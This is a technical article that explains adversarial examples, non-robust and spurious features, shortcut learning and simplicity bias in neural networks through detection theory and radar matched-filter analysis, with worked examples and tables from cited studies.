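| Designed not to transfer, ℓ∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Designed not to transfer, ℓ2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new disturbances fooled the attacked network almost every time, but the next network learned nothing useful from them. Under the ℓ∞ limit, that network gave 76% of normal test images the shifted label, so it had learned to match the visible objects to the wrong labels.

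Nakkiran also constructed a task with no faint features to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted nearly all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This resembles Tanay and Griffin's experiment, in which a linear classifier became fragile by fitting images of pure noise. Both detectors were vulnerable because they had departed from the optimum.

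In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted that such errors exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. They argued that networks would still be vulnerable without these errors, because ordinary attacks also work by reversing useful features. The new disturbances do not transfer between networks, and networks do not learn from them, which fits the team's explanation of transfer.

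Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the relabelling effect doesn't require disturbances. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63% of test images correctly, and used it to label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had labelled wrongly, with their wrong labels. The new network reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on what the original network has learned.

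Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own explanation, since the new network can only do well if the features it learns also work on new images. They also noted that Nakkiran's relabelled images matched the attacked network's outputs just as well, but networks trained on them did not gain its abilities. The relabelling experiments are therefore good evidence that ordinary attacks manipulate patterns that predict the label, but they can't show that networks give those patterns the weights an optimal detector would.

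### How common each kind is

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions of the relabelling experiment and measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. Training on altered CIFAR-10 images gave 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. With disturbances designed not to transfer, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%.

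To classify an attack on one network, they showed the original and altered images to four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If these networks' outputs hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the first network. When each pixel value could change by at most 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network left the other networks' outputs almost unchanged. The share fell to 15% at 5/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255, a common limit in such research. Small attacks therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while larger ones nearly always change something the other networks also respond to.

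Their measure counts anything the networks share as a feature of the data, though this could include flaws that come from the shared design. But the disturbances that affected only one network were less stable, which suggests a real difference. After the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of the images with these disturbances went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong label.

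The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. At a limit of 3/255, it reduced the share of quirks among successful attacks from 40% to 16%. But the disturbance needed to change the shared features had an average length of 0.38 with or without the method, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method can thus correct some of the departures from the optimum while leaving the detector just as dependent on faint features.

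### Removing faint features from the data

If faint features cause the vulnerability, training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make such images by changing unrelated photographs until an adversarially trained network responded to them as it did to the original training images. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had 85.4% accuracy on normal images and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. Under the same attacks, ordinary training on the original images gave 0% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 70.9%.

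Later tests showed less protection. In Crawford and colleagues' version, accuracy under attack was 42% at a limit of 3/255 but only 2% at 8/255. An adversarially trained network was 62% accurate at 8/255. Most successful attacks at that limit again changed features that several networks shared. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the supposedly robust images still contained faint features, which the network learned again during ordinary training.

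Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also found little robustness under stronger attacks, and questioned whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They made two sets of images from the Tiny-ImageNet collection, one containing only robust features and the other only non-robust ones. In ordinary supervised training, the robust images gave 88% of the accuracy that natural images gave, and the non-robust images gave 65%. With a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from images, the figures were 86% and 14%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

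Detection theory suggests a less surprising reading, because the weights Σ⁻¹μ are optimal for telling two classes apart, and the formula doesn't imply that the same features help with other tasks. In the two-feature example, B is the better evidence about the label but accounts for only 0.5% of the total variance, so a method that learns by restoring images could ignore it with almost no loss.

### When the noise changes

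In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images. After training on altered and relabelled images, a network classified 59% of tissue images correctly, compared with 11% by guessing. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% by guessing. Visible features may account for some of this accuracy because the researchers chose the targets at random.

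They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on faint features. They tested both kinds on normal images and on images with changes such as blur, added noise and altered contrast.

| Images | Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
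| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The ordinary networks were more accurate on normal images in all five collections, but less accurate on degraded images in all but the pneumonia X-rays. Mouton and colleagues note that training on degraded images might narrow the gap.

The two-feature example shows the same reversal. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to both features raises the error rate of the originally optimal detector from 0.05% to 36%, because the weight of 100 on B now mostly amplifies noise. The error rate of the detector that uses only A rises from 16% to 17%. A detector designed for the noisier inputs would give A and B nearly equal weight and have an error rate of 15.5%.

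## How detectors come to rely on spurious features

Feature B in the two-feature example was faint, but it differed between the classes. Detectors also come to rely on inputs that carry no information about the class, or that carry it only in the training data. Detection theory can explain both. An optimal detector may use an uninformative input to cancel the noise in another input, and a detector trained on too few samples has partly random weights. A detector that was optimal in training can also fail when the statistics change.

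### Cancelling noise with a channel that has no signal

Suppose that one sensor on the scalp records a brain response s together with interference d from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that the best detector subtracts x₂, the channel with no signal, from x₁, the channel that has it. Its weights are (1, −1), so it responds as strongly to x₂ as to x₁. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable.

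The cancellation does not have to be perfect. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise has variance 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, with covariance −0.30. The formula Σ⁻¹μ gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁ even though it carries no signal. Using both channels reduces the error rate from 6.9% for x₁ alone to 1.0%. In general, when only x₁ carries signal, the weight on x₂ relative to x₁ is −Σ₁₂/Σ₂₂, which is large only if the shared noise is large compared with the variance of x₂.

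An attacker can exploit this. A typical input from the positive class is (1.5, 0), which scores 1.5. Lowering x₂ by 0.75 brings the score to zero without changing the channel that contains the signal. Yet x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so someone looking for spurious features by checking which inputs correlate with the label would miss it.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a matched filter, the filter is the weight vector Σ⁻¹μ and the pattern is the template μ. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and a single weight doesn't show which of these it contributes to.

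They also show how to get from one to the other. For a single score, the pattern is

a ∝ Σₓw

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. Each entry of a is, up to scale, the covariance between one input and the score. In the example with weights (1, 2), the formula gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. Weights and pattern are proportional for every filter only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

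Treating a model's weights as a description of the signal it detects can therefore lead to serious errors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to locate a brain function might cut in the wrong place. They add that weights can also mislead about timing, since a classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may put a large weight on activity before the stimulus, which it subtracts as a baseline.

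Methods for explaining neural networks can have the same problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), the importance scores from gradients and several related methods reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly on data with known suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) found that such methods don't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, an input that does correlate with the label.

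The pattern shows where the signal is, but predicting the effect of a disturbance requires the weights. In the example, the pattern assigns zero to x₂, although a change in x₂ can reverse the decision.

The evidence that trained detectors cancel noise in this way comes mainly from linear models. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which uses magnetic recordings, notes that decoders often put weight on sources with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. Haufe and colleagues expect nonlinear models to have the same difficulty. Noise cancellation would be hard to confirm in an image classifier, because without a known noise covariance there is no way to tell which weights serve that purpose.

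### Estimating the noise from too few samples

A radar must keep updating its estimate of the noise covariance Σ, because the noise changes as the antenna scans. In *Rapid Convergence Rate in Adaptive Arrays* (Reed, Mallett and Brennan, 1974), the aim was to speed up this adaptation. The resulting rule gives the cost of having few samples. Suppose that the engineer estimates Σ from K noise samples of N numbers each, inverts the estimate and multiplies it by the known template. Let ρ be the fraction of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio that the resulting filter keeps. On average,

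E[ρ] = (K + 2 − N) / (K + 1)

Besson (2021), in *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis*, derives this result for Gaussian noise and K ≥ N, and it holds for any true covariance. The average loss is (N − 1)/(K + 1), so a filter trained on K = 2N − 3 samples loses half the signal-to-noise ratio on average, and keeping 90% takes about 10N samples. The table applies the formula to N = 16 and two classes that an optimal detector would confuse 0.13% of the time.

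| Samples K | Average fraction kept | Error rate at that fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12% | 15% |
| 29 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 64 | 77% | 0.43% |
| 160 | 91% | 0.21% |

The requirement can be hard to meet. Liu and colleagues describe an airborne radar with 30 antenna elements and 40 pulses, so N is 1,200. Collecting 2N samples requires echoes from about 36 km of range, and the ground is unlikely to stay the same over that distance.

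Besson also derives that estimation error adds random weights to the optimal filter, at right angles to the template. The signal still passes at full strength, but the random weights let in extra noise. These weights tend to be largest in the directions where the training noise was weakest. Strong interference that was absent from the training samples can get through them even when the optimal filter would have blocked it completely.

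In white noise, ρ is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated weights and the template, so a detector that loses half the signal-to-noise ratio has weights tilted 45° from the template. At that tilt, with ‖μ‖ = 3σ, a disturbance of length 3σ can move a typical input to the boundary without changing the signal.

This looks much like what Tanay and Griffin found in their overfitted digit classifier, whose weights resembled random noise. But the formula doesn't carry over to neural networks, because the radar engineer knows the template, whereas a classifier has to learn it as well. The formula also applies to only one method, inverting the sample covariance, and doesn't show how well the best method could do. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training* (2026) derives a lower bound on the loss for any method.

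Taken literally, the formula would predict a loss of only 6% for a linear filter fitted to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each made up of 3,072 numbers. With fewer samples than dimensions, the sample covariance has no inverse and the formula does not apply, yet networks routinely learn something useful from such data. The form of the error plausibly carries over to networks, because weights fitted to limited data have a random part that responds to directions unrelated to the signal.

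### Correlations that fail in use

In the hospital example from the beginning, a detector can come to rely on the scanner mark even without correlated noise or a small sample. Let x₁ measure the visible signs of a tumour, with means of +1 and −1 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 1. Let x₂ measure the mark, with the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5. The optimal detector gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 4, and its error rate is 1.3%. The table shows how this detector performs at hospitals with other scanners.

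| Mark in use | Weights (1, 4) | x₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.3% | 16% |
| Unrelated to tumours | 33% | 16% |
| Reversed | 91% | 16% |

A radar engineer would call this a template mismatch. The detector's template is (1, 1), but the signal in use is (1, 0) or (1, −1).

A noise mismatch does similar damage to a detector that cancels noise. If x₁ = s + d, with s = ±1 and d of variance 1, subtracting x₂ = d removes every error. If x₂ later records independent noise of the same strength, subtracting it adds noise and raises the error rate to 24%, compared with 16% for x₁ alone.

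Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. They usually measure it by dividing the test inputs into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reporting the accuracy in the worst group. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give a formula for the error in that group. Let Δ_core be the difference in means between the classes when the spurious feature stays fixed, and Δ_spur the difference that the spurious feature makes within a class. For a linear classifier on Gaussian features, the worst-group error in the usual case is

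Φ((wᵀΔ_spur − wᵀΔ_core) / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

In the hospital example, Δ_core is (2, 0) and Δ_spur is (0, 2), and the formula gives the same 91%. The error exceeds 50% when the weights respond more to the spurious difference than to the core one.

Park and colleagues turned the formula into a training method. It penalises final-layer weights that point along Δ_spur, rewards those that point along Δ_core, and concentrates on the groups with the highest loss. They applied it to networks already trained on other data.

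Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five existing correction methods under harder conditions. They trained every network from scratch, in most tasks on only 800 images. In the two tasks shown in the table below, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 98% of these images, which left only eight training images in each of the two groups where they disagreed. In one of these tasks, which closely resembles the hospital example, the network had to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts.

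| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 68.7% | Delzer and Bender |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a watermark | 7.3% | 51.2% | Delzer and Bender |
| Water birds and land birds | Background | 69.1% | 91.2% | Park and colleagues |
| Blond hair | Gender | 62.6% | 91.4% | Park and colleagues |
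| Toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 63.7% | 74.0% | Park and colleagues |

For Delzer and Bender, the "after" column gives the result of the best of the five methods. This makes the corrections look more effective than they were, because a different method was best each time. The best method on tissue finds a direction inside the network that represents the colour cast and penalises sensitivity to it. The best on smiles alters images until the network changes its answer, then adds the altered images to the training set if a second, unbiased network recognises the changes as irrelevant. That method reached only 45.9% on tissue, and another made the smile network slightly worse. Each exceptional group had just two validation images, too few to choose a method's settings reliably.

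The uncorrected tissue network was 99% accurate on validation images with the same mix of hospitals and colours, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. It also classified all its training images correctly, including the exceptional ones, which it had evidently memorised. Sampling error and mismatch both contributed, because with so few exceptions the network could fit each one separately and keep the shortcut for everything else.

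Correction can also reduce average accuracy, which is expected if the shortcut is useful evidence on ordinary data. In Park and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 92.7% for hair colour and from 85.4% to 81.7% for comments, but rose for birds.

Language-model agents can learn shortcuts too, as classifiers of images and text do. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents trained on factual questions, which required a web search, and mathematics questions, which required running code. The factual questions included an irrelevant pair of tags. When the same tags appeared on a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

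### A side effect of regularisation

In the hospital example, the mark is extra evidence because x₁ is noisy. If the core feature contains all the information the inputs carry about the label, the optimal detector gives the spurious feature no weight, however strongly the two features correlate. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that ordinary linear regression finds this solution with enough data, but that a penalty on large weights prevents this.

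Suppose the core and spurious features both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is the core feature plus a little independent noise. Without a penalty, the best weights are 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, they become about 0.73 and 0.23, because the two features are nearly interchangeable and two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

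The penalty is meant to reduce the random part of the weights that comes from limited data. Bombari and Mondelli show that, under certain conditions, the penalty that minimizes test error lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A designer who tunes the penalty for ordinary accuracy will therefore get a detector that relies to some extent on the spurious feature.

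Removing the penalty may not reduce larger models' reliance on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli also analysed models with many more parameters than training examples, in which a fixed random layer feeds a trained one. Such a model behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when it is trained without one. In their experiments, two-layer networks trained with almost no penalty still relied on the colour of digits and on the background in images of boats and trucks.

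### Choosing among equally predictive features

If two independent features are equally noisy and equally predictive, Σ⁻¹μ gives them equal weight. If each feature predicts the label perfectly, a detector can use either or both without error, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no reason to prefer one. However, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that when every feature was fully predictive, trained networks relied only on the simplest. This held across network designs, training methods and data sets.

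In these experiments, a feature is simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes along it. For example, one coordinate might need only a single threshold, while another, along which the classes alternate in three bands, needs two. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, in such a case, the weights on the simple coordinate stay larger than those on the complex one. It also notes that networks can rely on a simple feature even when it predicts the label less well. This departs from the optimal detector in detection theory, which would not give up accuracy for a simpler boundary.

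One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a strong feature reduces the network's response to the others. This is plausible because, under the usual training loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Once a simple feature has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the example has one-fiftieth of its earlier influence, so the network learns little about a second feature from it.

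*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference for simple features by the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct its errors. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 98% of the time, while the true rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.14 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description only after about 6,400 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order this kind of calculation predicts. More data does not always help, because it can also favor a complex feature that is itself unreliable.

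Researchers disagree about what causes the bias toward simple features, and even about what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it matches the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract and use it), and notes that availability has no agreed mathematical definition. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes one analysis in which ReLU networks favour available features and linear models do not, and another in which even networks with random weights favour simple functions. The second result would mean that the bias comes from the network's design rather than its training. *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) finds that a network may be unable to learn a feature at all, depending on the feature's direction in the input space.

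The claim about linear models needs qualifying, because Bombari and Mondelli found that linear regression with a penalty on the weights also favours features whose variation is concentrated in a few strong directions. When they partly whitened the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, the model relied less on the backgrounds. In the example with correlation 0.9, tripling the amplitude of the spurious feature raises its contribution to the output by about a third, although the feature predicts the label no better than before.

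The bias toward simple features is also less absolute than the first experiments suggested. Delzer and Bender's networks relied almost entirely on simple spurious features such as a watermark, and their worst-group accuracy was 12% or less. When the spurious feature was gender, which a network must infer from many details of a face, worst-group accuracy was 38% or more. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks learn complex features when the simple ones predict the label only in some subgroups.

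How to repair a detector depends on whether the network has failed to compute the core feature or has given it too little weight. Retraining the final layer on balanced data fixes only the weighting. Delzer and Bender retrained the tissue network's final layer on 32 balanced images and raised its worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 23.0%, far below the 68.7% of the best method. This poor result doesn't establish that the feature was missing, because they had so few images and had already used them in the original training.

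## What a detector accepts besides its template

A detector can have exactly the right weights and still accept inputs that look nothing like its template. A linear detector's score depends only on the input's component along the weights, so adding anything at right angles to them leaves the score unchanged. The detector therefore accepts every input on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space.

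In the earlier example of the template (1, −1, 1, 1) in white noise, the template itself scores 4, but so does (4, 0, 0, 0). Adding (50, 50, 0, 0) to either input doesn't change its score, because the contributions of the two 50s cancel.

The template is also not the highest-scoring input. If every coordinate must lie between −1 and 1, the template (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5) scores 1.11, but (1, −1, 1, 1) scores 1.7. The second input keeps the template's signs but raises every magnitude to 1. A search for a detector's highest-scoring input will therefore usually miss the template.

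None of this is a defect by the standard of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With σ = 1, the input (40, 0, 0, 0) has a likelihood ratio of e³⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁶, in favour of the signal. Its first coordinate is 39 standard deviations from what the signal would produce and 40 from what noise would produce. The lemma only compares these two hypotheses, and neither ever produces such an input, so the detector's response to it has no effect on the error rates, but the response matters once inputs can come from a third source.

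### Measuring the mismatch

Radar engineers regularly deal with signals that don't exactly match the detector's template. Liu and colleagues point out that antenna errors or a manoeuvring target can make a genuine echo differ from the template. The engineer then wants a robust detector, which still responds to the altered signal. A jammer can also reach the receiver through the antenna's sidelobes, directions outside the main beam where the antenna still has some sensitivity, and the engineer wants a selective detector to reject it. The choice also depends on the task. *CFAR Feature Plane* (Coluccia, Fascista and Ricci, 2019) recommends some robustness while a radar is searching and selectivity when it has to locate a target.

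In these systems the template μ is the pattern that an echo from one particular direction produces across the antenna elements. If the signal that arrives is p instead, engineers measure the mismatch by

cos²θ = (pᵀΣ⁻¹μ)² / [(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)(pᵀΣ⁻¹p)]

This is the squared cosine of the angle between the two signals after whitening. It is 1 if p is a multiple of the template and 0 if the whitened signals are at right angles.

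Whitening can make a small mismatch much larger. Han, Pallotta and colleagues (2020), in *A Sparse Learning Approach to the Design of Radar Tunable Architectures*, simulated an eight-element antenna in which the noise in neighbouring elements has a correlation of 0.95. For an echo 2° away from the expected direction, the squared cosine between the echo and the template is 0.94 before whitening and 0.52 after. The two differ mainly in directions where this noise is weak, so the difference is easy to detect.

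If the noise covariance is known, a signal with mismatch θ changes the matched filter's score as much as a matching signal with cos²θ times its power. A signal with cos²θ = 0.01 therefore needs 100 times the power (20 dB more) to reach the same score as a matching signal. This protects a radar against weak interference, but a jammer can often supply the extra power because its signal travels only one way, while an echo travels out and back.

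In white noise, cos²θ averages 1/n for a signal in a random direction. This is equivalent to the √n gain that aimed disturbances have over random ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, the difference is about 35 dB.

### Penalising energy outside the template

In radar detection, the strength of an echo and the exact covariance of the noise are unknown. *Joint ML-Bayesian Approach to Adaptive Radar Detection* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that no detector is the most powerful for all values of these unknowns. Engineers have therefore developed many detectors, which differ mainly in how they treat the part of the input that doesn't fit the template.

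Let S be the sum of zₖzₖᵀ over K noise samples zₖ, which is K times the estimated covariance. After whitening with S, the energy of the input x splits into a part along the template and a remainder:

a = (μᵀS⁻¹x)² / (μᵀS⁻¹μ)

r = xᵀS⁻¹x − a

Radar data are complex numbers, but the formulas have the same form. The adaptive matched filter (AMF) uses a as its score. Kelly's 1986 test uses a/(1 + a + r). The adaptive coherence estimator (ACE) uses a/(a + r), which is the squared cosine of the angle between the whitened input and the whitened template.

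Kelly's test is equivalent to a threshold on a/(1 + r), and ACE to a threshold on a/r. The table gives these simpler scores for three made-up inputs and also includes a fourth detector, ABORT.

| Detector | Score | Good match (a = 2, r = 0.5) | Loud, off-template (a = 2, r = 20) | Faint, good match (a = 0.02, r = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMF | a | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Kelly's test | a/(1 + r) | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
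| ACE | a/r | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| ABORT | (1 + a)/(1 + r) | 2 | 0.14 | 1.01 |

The AMF ignores r. Its acceptance region is two half-spaces, one for the template and one for its negative, because squaring removes the sign. ACE depends only on the shape of the input, so its acceptance region is a double cone around the template. It gives the faint input the same score as the strong one, which is useful when the noise level at the place under test is unknown. However, ACE does not use a signal's strength as evidence. Kelly's test behaves like the AMF when r is small compared with 1 and like ACE when r is large.

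The adaptive beamformer orthogonal rejection test (ABORT) changes the null hypothesis from noise alone to noise plus a fictitious signal that is orthogonal to the template after whitening. A loud off-template input then fits the null hypothesis better than it fits the template, so the detector tends to reject it. A later version, W-ABORT, uses the true noise covariance to define orthogonality and is more selective.

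ABORT is more selective than Kelly's test because the energy it requires along the template rises faster as r grows. Kelly's test requires a ≥ c(1 + r), while ABORT requires a ≥ c′(1 + r) − 1, and c′ must be larger than c for the two to have the same false-alarm rate.

As the power of an off-template signal increases, a and r grow together and their ratio settles near cos²θ/(1 − cos²θ). If that limit is below the detector's threshold, no amount of power will reliably get the signal accepted, whereas the AMF has no such limit.

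### What selectivity costs

Liu and colleagues compared versions of the AMF and ABORT detectors that let the template vary within a two-dimensional space. The two had similar detection rates for matched signals. Given enough power, the AMF could detect 90% of mismatched signals even at cos²θ = 0, while ABORT detected fewer than half at any power when cos²θ was under 0.55.

The AMF estimated the noise covariance from only 24 samples of 12 numbers each, so a strong signal at right angles to the template, which should add nothing to a, still contributes to it through the random weights that Besson's analysis predicts.

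In Han and colleagues' simulations, the more selective detectors missed more matched signals. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 32 noise samples, the AMF and Kelly's test detected practically every matched signal, while the more selective W-ABORT and ACE detected 89% and 83%.

They also tested signals arriving 2° off the expected direction. With 16 noise samples, the AMF detected 32% of them and Kelly's test detected 15%. With 40 samples, the rates rose to 77% and 60%, so better knowledge of the noise made both detectors accept more off-template signals. Whether these detections are mistakes depends on the signal's source. The main beam is about 8.7° wide, so the signal could easily come from a real aircraft slightly to one side of where the radar is pointing.

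Their own detectors reported fewer than 10% of these signals. These detectors first estimate which few directions best explain the data, and report a target only if the expected direction is among them. A radar that uses such a detector has to test the neighbouring directions separately or it will miss the aircraft. Placing the candidate directions closer together made the detectors more selective, but they also missed more matched signals.

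Coluccia and colleagues avoided part of this loss by applying a likelihood-ratio test to two numbers computed from a and r, with an assumed signal strength as an adjustable setting. With the setting at 20 dB, the detector behaved almost exactly like the AMF. At 10 dB, it detected matched signals as well as Kelly's test did, while strongly rejecting signals with cos²θ = 0.65. In its formula, a large r caps the score however large a becomes, and at 10 dB the cap is low enough to cause these rejections. But the detector can't tell a jammer with cos²θ = 0.65 from a genuine echo with the same mismatch, so it rejects both.

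### The acceptance regions of image classifiers

A neural network's acceptance region has no simple formula, but researchers can sample it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with probability above 0.9, which they call the network's perceptual manifold. They argue that this set has far more dimensions than the set of natural images in the class, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

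To draw a sample, the researchers started with an image of uniform random noise, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the class probability fastest, resetting any value that left that range, and stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million such images per class and estimated the dimension of the collection in two ways.

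The first estimate is the participation ratio. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances of the samples along their principal axes, the perpendicular directions in which they vary independently. The ratio is

d_PR = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, it equals 10. If a few directions dominate, it is close to the number of those directions.

The second estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. In a space of d dimensions, the ratio of the second-nearest distance to the nearest exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. The method finds the d that best fits the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with d, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

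| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |

The standard network classified 94.8% of normal test images correctly but none of the attacked images. The images it accepted looked like noise. On ImageNet, with a probability threshold of 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

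### How to read the dimensions

These participation ratios need careful interpretation because the samples start as noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. At the ImageNet image size, the ratio would be about 131,000. The results for standard networks are therefore close to what the starting images alone would give. They do show something striking about distance, which is that a tiny change to nearly any noise image is enough for a network to confidently accept it as any class.

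A matched filter would also get close to the maximum. Raising its score moves every noise image along the weight vector, which can remove variation in that direction but leaves the other 3,071 unchanged. This is true however far away the boundary is. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white task, the linear classifier had no adversarial examples even though its acceptance region was a half-space. So a detector can have a high-dimensional acceptance region and still be robust, at least for some tasks.

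Strictly speaking, the acceptance region of any such network has the full 3,072 dimensions, because the class probability changes continuously and an image just above the threshold stays above it after a small enough change in any direction. The same is true of people, who still recognise a photograph of a cat with faint noise in every pixel. Nobody has sampled the set of all images that people would call a cat, and the natural photographs in the comparison are only a small part of it.

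Salvatore and colleagues also describe a standard network's region as filling nearly all of image space. This can't be true of its volume. Two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so the ten regions don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the space.

Ford and colleagues' distance formula implies that a region can be tiny and still lie close to almost every image. If a half-space with weights spread over many pixels contains only one in a million uniform noise images, its boundary is about 1.4 away from a typical noise image, whereas two noise images are typically about 23 apart.

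### Dimension, distance and robustness

Salvatore and colleagues derive a link between dimension and distance for a simple model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. Its centre and the starting image are both uniformly random, so they differ by 1/6 in mean square in each coordinate. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

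where R is the root-mean-square radius. The first term counts the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. The second is the distance still to be covered in the directions it has, if the image lies beyond its radius.

For D = 3,072 and a small d, the squared distance is about 500. The reported value for a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30 is about 50. The formula gives 11 for this ellipsoid because it replaces it with a sphere. When d equals D, the first term disappears and only the radii matter. Since real acceptance regions are all full-dimensional, their size and shape must explain the differences between networks.

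To test the link, they measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under attack. Networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower participation ratios. The average squared distance from a noise image to the accepted image the search found rose from nearly zero to about 600. In a check on the truck class, searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances, which closely tracked the distances from noise.

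The correlation is clear, but it is partly a product of the method, because the dimension and the distance come from the same search. If a network is robust to small changes, the search has to move each noise image further, so it can replace more of the original noise with patterns that the samples share.

The threshold adds to this effect. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to test images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many of these images. Standard networks often assign 95% or more. Setting the threshold according to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

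The sample is missing one class from each of two networks, because the search failed there, and the researchers left out networks that hide their gradients. The nearest-neighbour estimates were still rising at a million samples, though the order of the networks stayed the same.

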